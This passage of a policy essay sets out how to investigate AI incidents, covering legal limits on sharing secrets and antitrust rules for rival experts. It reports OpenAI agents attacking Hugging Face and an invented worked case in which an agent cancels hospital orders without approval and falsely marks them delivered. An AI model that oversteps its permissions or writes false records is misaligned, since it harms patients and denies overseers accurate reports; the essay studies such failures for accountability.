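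The reader must understand two unfamiliar systems, which could take weeks, and may misunderstand either one. Neither company can fully check the reader's reasoning, so a second reader should repeat part of the work. Both companies would agree on few people for the role. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

These arrangements also depend on the affected developer's staff, who have to know what they may tell outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the incident.

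Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals from OpenAI to contact with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, which she could still open because the company had not removed an old permission.

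OpenAI disputes their account. It says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, that their misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, and that it does not fire people for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It has not said publicly what that breach was.

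Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the events before the firings. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, of passing on the information. They asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information, and the three researchers deny giving any to outsiders.

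thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's record. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not settle what happened, and the evidence that might settle it is still private.

The dispute arose partly because the boundaries were unclear. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from it first. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would harm any future inquiry, whoever is right about the firings.

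Before interviews begin, an investigator should agree with the affected developer in writing on who may speak, about what, and through which channel. The channel should create a record that both sides can consult. The developer should promise not to punish anyone for what they say through this channel, and to raise any suspected leak with the investigator before acting. A rival's expert needs the same promise from their own employer.

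Federal law offers staff only limited protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not normally cover telling METR or a rival's engineer, and it may not help after an incident in which nobody suspects a violation.

### What a federal investigator may pass on

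Federal officials also need legal authority to share a company's secrets. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information learned through official work unless the law authorises it. The Act covers trade secrets and a company's processes, operations and "style of work". A convicted employee loses their job and faces a penalty that can include up to a year in prison.

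An official may give a rival's expert public information, or ask a general question that reveals nothing confidential about the affected developer. A non-disclosure agreement signed by the expert does not give the official legal authority to share confidential records. The simplest solution is written consent from the affected developer that names the expert and the categories of material to be shared. Likewise, the official cannot pass the rival's confidential answers to the affected developer without the rival's consent.

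The government could instead appoint the expert as a temporary federal employee. The expert could see the file as part of the job, and describing it to their usual employer would be a crime. But another statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, generally bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects their outside employer's finances. A rival's engineer would probably need a waiver to investigate a competitor, and the developer under investigation would object to the waiver.

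Congress can also authorise sharing in advance. The NTSB's statute lets it publish trade-secret information when necessary to protect health and safety, after it gives the owner notice and a chance to comment. Either of the bills to create an AI investigation board could include a similar provision, along with rules for showing secrets to outside experts.

These criminal penalties do not apply to a private evaluator that a company invites in. The evaluator's duties come mainly from its contract. A federal investigator who needs the developer's consent should ask for it when first requesting the records, because a developer that has already read them and knows how bad they look has more reason to refuse.

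## Staying within antitrust law

The affected developer can agree to let competitors see its secrets, but its consent cannot waive antitrust law, which also protects customers and other competitors. An inquiry that brings rivals' engineers together therefore needs limits on what they tell one another.

The antitrust risk depends mostly on who hears a statement and what they can do with it. A Google engineer who tells a public investigator what a log shows has made no agreement with a competitor. But if engineers from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tell one another when their next models will come out, or how fast they plan to add new abilities, each company could use that information to compete less hard. The risk is greatest when rivals decide together that a competitor's product must stay off the market.

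### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between two or more separate parties. Even if competitors signed nothing, courts can infer an agreement from what they say to one another and do afterwards. Courts condemn the worst agreements "per se", without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that this category includes agreements to limit output as well as price-fixing. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

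The Supreme Court set out the steps of the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, for example by producing a better product. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. An inquiry in which rival experts see only the records that explain a failure should do well under this test. If the experts also exchange launch plans, the companies would struggle at the last step, because the inquiry could have been done without the plans.

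Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than engineers might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer can decide on its own to hold back a model it considers dangerous, but developers who agree to hold back their models can't defend the agreement by citing the danger alone. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to be much more suspicious of companies that agree to slow down than of companies that pay for joint safety research and each set their own timetable.

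Mistakes are expensive. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

### Exchanging information

Competitors can also violate antitrust law by sharing information, even without agreeing what to do with it. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, since they can make a market work better. Courts look at the structure of the industry and the type of information. They worry most when a few companies sell similar products and the information is current, private and specific to one company.

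Only a few companies sell frontier models, so the type of information they share matters a great deal. Competitors would learn little about anyone's prices or next launch from a record of what an agent did in July, but they could use the affected developer's schedule for its next training run to estimate how much time they have before its next model.

Sending the information through an intermediary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Several Atlantic City casinos gave current, unpublished room prices and occupancy figures to a software company, which recommended prices to each of them. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accuses them of fixing prices this way, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas casinos the year before, although the allegations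 differed. In September the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop a large property manager from using rent-setting software that draws on other landlords' private data.

A neutral reviewer who compares two AI companies' records is also an intermediary between them, so the reviewer should pass on conclusions about the failure and leave out anything that would help one company predict what the other will do next.

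Until 2023, federal guidelines for health care described a kind of information exchange between companies that the government would not normally challenge. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it by weight. An AI body collecting incident statistics could barely have met those conditions, because there are few frontier developers and the largest would dominate the figures.

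### Judging a competitor's product

Rivals who test or rate one another's products have sometimes ended up in court. Radiant Burners, which made gas burners, alleged that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its product after tests that competing manufacturers influenced, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for its burners. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act. The alleged conduct went beyond an unfavorable review because the refusal to supply gas amounted to a boycott.

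In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the National Fire Protection Association, a private safety organisation, to approve plastic pipes for protecting electrical wiring in buildings. Competitors that made steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. Although many states copied the association's code into law, the Supreme Court held that the steel companies had no antitrust immunity, because they had an economic interest in the outcome and had manipulated a private body.

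An unfavourable opinion carries much less antitrust risk if nobody agrees to act on it. When an eye doctors' academy called a new operation experimental and urged caution, surgeons who performed it sued. An appeals court in Chicago rejected their claim in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), because the academy had not stopped its members from performing the operation or punished those who did.

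Each rival expert should give a separate technical opinion, and the lead investigator should write any recommendation about the affected developer's product. A regulator with the legal power can order the product off the market. Without an order, each company has to decide independently whether to change its own products or stop doing business with the affected developer.

### Talking to the government

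Antitrust law lets companies ask the government to act against a competitor, even if they hope to profit. This protection is called Noerr-Pennington, after two Supreme Court cases. In 1961, the Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to a misleading publicity campaign that railroads had run for laws that would hurt truckers. In 1965, it extended the protection to efforts to influence executive officials, and a later case added agencies and courts.

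The protection has a "sham" exception for companies that use a government process to harm a competitor and do not care about the outcome. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and its purpose is to hurt a competitor through the process itself. A rival that repeatedly filed baseless incident reports to keep OpenAI's engineers busy might lose its protection.

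Deliberate lies are also risky. The Supreme Court has tolerated misleading claims in political campaigns but warned in 1972 that misrepresentations in a formal proceeding may not be immune. Courts disagree about how broadly that warning applies. An investigator should have rival experts sign their statements and confirm that they are accurate, which also helps the inquiry count as a formal proceeding.

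The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects requests to government from antitrust liability, so a rival that criticises OpenAI to a private evaluator such as METR can't rely on it in the same way. The criticism would probably still be lawful, because giving an opinion isn't an agreement to restrain trade. But the rival's expert has stronger protection if a public body leads the investigation.

The protection also doesn't cover everything companies do to obtain a law. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even though its goal was legislation. AI companies can jointly ask Congress for a pause, but they can't agree to withhold their models until Congress acts.

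Companies do not gain antitrust immunity just because officials attend their meetings. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that government employees had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that this made no difference, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. In early December 2026 members of the Trump administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the voluntary safety accord that the companies had signed in September. They agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting minimum internal controls, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Safety controls are a much less suspicious subject than prices, but the officials' presence would not have protected the companies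 if they had also discussed release dates.

### What guidance exists

For more than twenty years, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" where the government would rarely object. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in July that nothing had replaced the guidelines. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and in mid-November antitrust specialists were still calling for it.

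The most relevant surviving document is a 2014 statement from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, it treats the exchange of technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that AI agents have begun to leave messages for one another in shared files is similar to a cyber threat warning. The statement does not cover discussions of prices, output, customers or strategic plans, such as whether to delay the next generation of agents.

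Companies can get more specific advice by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 it wrote such a letter for the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to help energy companies share information about threats to their computers and equipment. The department had no objection as long as the companies shared only security information and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. An AI inquiry could adopt almost the same limits.

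The letters cover only proposed conduct, so the companies have to ask before the experts start. A letter does not bind private plaintiffs, although a judge may find it persuasive. Ordinary reviews can take months, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. An investigator could ask for a similar promise after an AI incident. A standing industry body like the nuclear operators' INPO could get its procedures reviewed before any incident.

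Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, if companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of a joint research project, anyone who sues them over it can generally recover only actual losses, not triple damages, and courts have to apply the rule of reason. This might suit companies that jointly develop a test for an inquiry. Holland & Knight caution that the protection is only partial. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

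### The dispute over an exemption

That argument began with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 12 September 2026. He called on AI companies to slow down and coordinate on safety, and acknowledged that antitrust law stood in the way of some of his proposals. He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But his proposals went well beyond conversations. According to Holland & Knight, he also suggested that companies could coordinate limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI.

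OpenAI agreed with the goal but did not think it needed a waiver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company does not need to wait for an exemption or new law before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared the talks with cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

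The talks were about creating a standards body. They began before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

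The lack of oversight would put the new body in a weaker legal position than FINRA. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their telephone links with two Texas brokerage firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The law allowed the exchange to regulate itself, but the Supreme Court still held it liable under antitrust law, partly because no government agency could review the decision. An AI body with no supervisor and no special law would have a weaker defence than the exchange had if it ruled against a competitor after an incident.

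Antitrust officials of both parties opposed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption. Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, argued that existing law dealt with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.

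Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the current rules left room for safety work and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". That assurance may not last, because Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division permanently. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Mondaq quotes both men.

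*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed its own structure for safety talks. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

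Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) did not want an exemption. The most common view was to rely on existing law, with guidance or business review letters to clarify it. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies accept any harm to competition in exchange for safety benefits, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). At least one would accept an exemption, for fear that informal coordination would gradually spread.

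Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They claim the companies agreed to slow development, reducing the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but argue that competitors aren't allowed to settle the matter among themselves. They don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

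The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement and a loss, and public statements of support for an essay may not amount to an agreement. Proving a loss may also be hard. The Legal 500 notes that a judge recently dismissed a consumer case against Google's search business because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Still, the lawsuit shows that assurances from officials are not enough, because the government does not control who else sues.

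The two sides disagree more about slowing development than about investigating incidents. Neither side claimed that an engineer needs an antitrust exemption to explain a log to an investigator. An exemption would matter more if the investigator wanted the companies to agree on a pause, but the investigator can avoid that problem by recommending a pause to the government instead.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

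Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data.

The first category would probably cover much of the analysis in a case like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could show Anthropic's engineers how its agents had behaved, and the engineers could describe similar behaviour in Anthropic's agents. The exemption would be less useful when a system worked as designed but the design was harmful, as might be the case if an AI system gave thousands of patients the wrong dose. Because the bill concerns sharing information, it does not seem to let companies agree on a penalty, a pause or a ban for a competitor's model.

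It is uncertain whether the proposed exemption will become law. Claims Journal's source said in mid-September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The House has passed its version of the bill, but in July the Senate did not get enough votes to begin debating its own. Negotiators were still working on the final text at the start of December, when much of the public argument was about exports of AI chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Until Congress passes an exemption, an investigator should plan without one.

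### Emergency routes

Two laws offer antitrust protection in narrower circumstances. The first, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets private companies share signs of a cyber threat and help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate it without breaking antitrust law. It expressly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges about future competitive plans. It would cover rivals who helped trace which computers an AI agent had attacked. It is a poor fit for investigating how training produced the agent's behaviour, unless the answer would help stop the attack.

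The 2015 law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House's defence bill would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the law lapses, exchanges made before the deadline keep their protection. For later exchanges, companies would have to rely on the 2014 statement, which expresses the agencies' views but gives no immunity.

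The second law is the Defense Production Act. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, though they must prove that they acted within its terms. The Act's expiry clause has long exempted Section 708, so this power has not depended on renewals of the rest of the Act.

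The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 during the pandemic to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The agreement took effect in August 2020, about five months after the president declared a national emergency. A similar delay would be too long for most inquiries, but such an agreement could help if an AI system kept causing harm for months and several companies had to work together to stop it. The government could also draft the terms in advance.

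### European law

Companies that sell AI in Europe must also follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is informal coordination that falls short of an agreement. The treaty exempts cooperation that improves products or promotes technical progress, but only if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

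The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain that if one company reveals its plans and a competitor listens without objecting, EU law generally presumes that the competitor took the plans into account. A single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply. An expert who hears a rival's release date should therefore object at once, leave if the conversation continues and report the disclosure. The guidelines suggest using clean teams or an independent trustee when companies have a good reason to share sensitive data.

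### What rival experts may discuss

An antitrust lawyer working for the investigator should attend any meeting that includes experts from more than one company, and should approve its agenda. If a sensitive fact is relevant to the cause of the incident, such as a launch date that led staff to cut testing short, the investigator can ask the affected developer about it separately. The lists below assume that no special exemption applies.

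Experts from different companies may discuss these subjects with one another while the investigator's staff are present:

- public facts about the incident, and published research
- how a type of failure appears in logs, and which records would help tell its possible causes apart
- the method and results of a test that the investigator has approved
- technical signs of a continuing threat, and ways to detect or stop it

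They may discuss these only with the investigator:

- their own company's unpublished incidents, safeguards and detection times, if their employer has agreed
- their own company's training methods, on the same condition
- whether the affected developer took reasonable precautions
- whether a regulator should restrict a product or impose a new rule on the whole industry

They may not discuss these with one another at all, including during breaks and in private messages:

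- prices, costs, customers, or the pay and hiring of staff
- release dates, planned abilities, or future spending on computing power
- how fast their companies, or the industry, should develop new models
- whether to withhold a product, or to stop dealing with the affected developer

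## Running the inquiry, with a worked case

The following case is invented, including the companies and numbers. Halvern is the affected developer, and Corvane and Tilden are competing frontier developers. Pellworth, a wholesaler that supplies hospitals, uses a Halvern agent to manage its orders. The agent may propose a change to an order, but a Pellworth employee has to approve it.

At 10 p.m. one Saturday, the agent starts cancelling orders without approval. By Tuesday morning it has cancelled 2,140 and marked them all as delivered. Eleven hospitals run short of supplies, and two postpone operations. The lead investigator is a federal office with six staff and no power to compel anyone, so the whole inquiry depends on signed agreements.

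### The first 72 hours

At six on Tuesday morning, a hospital asks Pellworth about missing supplies that Pellworth's records list as delivered. Pellworth calls Halvern at eight, and Halvern switches off Pellworth's agent by eleven. Halvern phones the lead investigator that afternoon.

The 72 hours should start when somebody notices the incident, because the harm may be over by then. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the 72 hours had started with the first action, they would have run out before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

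The investigator starts by preserving evidence. On Tuesday evening Halvern signs a one-page promise to stop routine deletion and keep the agent's model, the copies saved during its training, the logs and the staff's messages. The promise matters because state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Two investigators also spend five hours each copying Pellworth's own records. The agent has already written false entries, so they want records that Halvern doesn't control.

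Meanwhile, the same agent is working for 214 other customers. The investigator sends the other frontier developers a short description of the pattern in the logs, and Corvane and Tilden each lend an engineer for a two-hour call with Halvern's staff. An investigator chairs the call and an antitrust lawyer listens. Corvane's engineer suggests searching for orders that the agent closed seconds apart. Halvern finds 46 more unauthorised cancellations at three other customers and switches the agent off everywhere.

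Using rivals more widely is reasonable at this stage because hospitals are still at risk and Halvern can check the suggestion within an hour, whatever Corvane's motives. The engineers hear about patterns in logs but see no training records. They aren't allowed to answer the investigator's later questions because they now know whose agent it was. The investigator checks anything they said before using it as evidence.

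The arrangement ends at six on Friday morning unless the investigator extends it in writing, one day at a time. Without a fixed end, the competitors' engineers might still be on the calls when discussion turned to causes. A real investigator could also consult the voluntary incident-response practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

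### Twelve questions

On Friday three investigators spend the day writing down what the inquiry has to find out and who could answer each question.

| | Question | Who answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which version of the agent ran at Pellworth? | Logs and Halvern's staff | 6 |
| 2 | What instructions and permissions did it have? | Logs and Halvern's staff | 10 |
| 3 | Which orders did it cancel, and when? | Logs and Halvern's staff | 40 |
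| 4 | Who noticed, and when? | Logs and Halvern's staff | 14 |
| 5 | Had customers complained before? | Logs and Halvern's staff | 20 |
| 6 | What reasons did the agent write down? | Independent evaluator | 120 |
| 7 | Are the records complete? | Independent evaluator | 60 |
| 8 | Does the behaviour recur in a rebuilt copy of the system? | Independent evaluator | 160 |
| 9 | Did it happen at other customers? | Independent evaluator | 80 |
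| 10 | How could training have led the agent to cancel orders? | Corvane and Tilden, separately | 16 |
| 11 | Why did it mark them as delivered? | Corvane and Tilden, separately | 10 |
| 12 | How quickly do other developers notice such behaviour? | Corvane and Tilden, separately | 24 |

The rivals also spend six hours on a control case, bringing their share to 56 of the 566 hours, or about a tenth. The evaluator's 420 hours are plausible. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. That is about 240 working hours on one subject.

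### The terms

Nobody outside Halvern, Pellworth and the investigator's office sees any evidence until everyone has signed, which takes until day 11. Corvane's lawyers use up four of those days. There are five documents:

- Halvern's agreement with the lead investigator sets out the twelve questions, the staff available for interview and the kinds of information Halvern may ask to remove. It covers the period from the start of the suspect training stage to the day Halvern fixes the fault, and the investigator may extend it.
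- Halvern's written consent names each outsider and what that person may see. Without it, federal staff could break the law by sharing the material.
- Corvane and Tilden each sign a separate undertaking. It names the engineers they will release, says what those engineers may reveal, and promises neither to reward nor to punish them for their answers. Each company also deposits a sealed, dated description of its own related work.
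- Each engineer declares any shares and job talks, and agrees not to discuss the case with reporters or with the other company.
- The evaluator's contract guarantees access to the records and the right to publish.

The investigator sets the scope of the inquiry because affected developers have reason to keep it narrow. After the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, complained to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the outside review and allowed reviewers data on only one week. Wijk and colleagues themselves say they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

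On day 9 the investigator publishes a two-page statement of what happened and which hospitals it affected. The statement doesn't mention causes.

### Two answers to each question

On day 14 the investigator sends Corvane and Tilden the same folder. Questions 10 and 11 are blind questions, six pages long, in which the hospital wholesaler becomes a book distributor. They include 40 lines of rebuilt logs. Question 12 asks for each company's own records. The control is an old case in which a customer's scheduling software caused duplicate payments, though the agent looked responsible. At each company one engineer handles the cases and a security colleague handles the records. Neither engineer reads Halvern's training records, so no clean team is needed. Both companies reply by day 18, and both engineers correctly guess that the book distributor's agent is Halvern's.

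The two companies' engineers agree on question 10. Halvern had rewarded the agent for finishing lists of tasks quickly, with no penalty for skipping an approval, and both engineers think this taught it to treat any closed order as a success. But their answers arrived 40 minutes apart and used the same unusual phrase, "queue-clearing reflex". The investigator asks each engineer where the phrase came from, and both cite the same conference talk. The investigator therefore counts the two answers as one opinion and looks for better evidence.

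The evaluator finds it by running two versions of the model 200 times each in the rebuilt system. The version Halvern saved before that training stage cancels orders without approval in two runs, and the released version does so in 58. Two hundred runs give a 98% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time. The evaluator could not have made this comparison if Halvern had deleted the older copy.

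The companies disagree on question 11. Corvane's engineer thinks the agent was hiding the cancellations, because a manager who saw them would have stepped in. Tilden's engineer points out that Pellworth's form offered only "open", "refer to manager" and "delivered", and that "delivered" was the only choice that let the agent finish its task. If Corvane is right, the agent deceived its users, which is a much more serious finding.

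A false record looks like deception but doesn't prove it was deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone cannot show that a model is working against its developer. The post adds that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. That is a reason to test Tilden's explanation, but not to assume it is correct.

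The investigator proposes adding a fourth choice to the form, "cancelled without approval". Before the test, each engineer writes down a prediction. Corvane's engineer expects the agent to keep choosing "delivered" for more than half of its unauthorised cancellations, and Tilden's expects it to do so for fewer than a tenth. Halvern sees the method in advance and does not object.

Halvern supplies the exact software and instructions that Pellworth used, because a small difference in setup can change the result. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the production ChatGPT setup.

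| Form | Runs | Runs with unauthorised cancellations | Marked "delivered" | Marked "cancelled without approval" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 58 | 58 | Not offered |
| With the fourth choice | 200 | 61 | 4 | 57 |

Tilden's prediction is correct, because the agent chose "delivered" in about 7% of the cases when it had an accurate alternative. Corvane's engineer objects that the agent may have realised it was in a test and behaved more honestly. The evaluator reads the agent's written reasoning for all 61 runs and finds that it mentioned a possible test in three of them. Excluding those three barely changes the result, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. The investigator concludes that the form explains most of the false entries, though the agent still had no right to cancel the orders.

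Corvane's engineer also gets the control wrong, blaming the agent's training, while Tilden's spots the scheduling fault. The mistake is a good reason to check Corvane's harsher answer to question 11 before relying on it, though one mistake can't establish a bias. Real controls will be harder to find. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 risk report documented 44 incidents at major developers, and investigators could use any whose causes are now known.

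The answers to question 12 are less flattering to the rivals than a general opinion might have been. Corvane has records of three similar incidents, which it noticed after four hours, nine hours and two days. Tilden has one, which it learned about from a customer after five days. Halvern also learned of its incident from a customer, after 58 hours. When the investigator asks how each rival searched, Tilden admits that it searched only complaints, so it may have missed other incidents. The investigator reports that Halvern's monitoring failed but declines to call it worse than its competitors'.

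### Correcting the draft and signing the report

On day 32 Halvern receives the factual chapters, without the analysis, and has five working days to respond. It asks for 17 changes. The investigator accepts 11 factual corrections, including one to a time-zone error that had put the first cancellation an hour early. Halvern also asks to remove four passages as trade secrets. The investigator replaces three with general descriptions but keeps the fourth, which gives the number of earlier complaints, because that number is embarrassing but not secret. The investigator refuses the last two requests, to call the incident "isolated", because three other customers had the same problem.

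Halvern can comment but cannot edit, and the investigator publishes a list of every removal and the reason for it. Existing arrangements are sometimes looser. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. After OpenAI issued its own account of the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley complained that it had "redacted many important details", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. A list of removals would at least let readers judge how much was missing.

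Corvane and Tilden each check only the paragraphs that describe their own answers. The lead investigator publishes the report on day 46 and is the only one to sign it. An appendix contains the rivals' answers and predictions, their ties to the industry and Corvane's remaining objection. The investigator's recommendations go to regulators and to Halvern, and neither rival has a say in them.

### When an inquiry goes wrong

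The Halvern inquiry went smoothly, but a real one needs penalties ready. The NTSB's 2024 investigation of Boeing is a useful example. On 5 January, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 Max 9. Boeing became a party to the investigation and signed the agency's terms two days later. On 25 June, one of its executives gave reporters unpublished details from the inquiry and speculated about the causes.

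The NTSB responded within two days. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the agency was producing, according to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The agency said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing would be the only party unable to question other participants. It also told the Justice Department, which was already investigating the company, about the disclosure. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of the details Boeing had shared were inaccurate or new even to the agency's own investigators. This was the agency's second warning to Boeing that year, and it had considered removing the company as a party.

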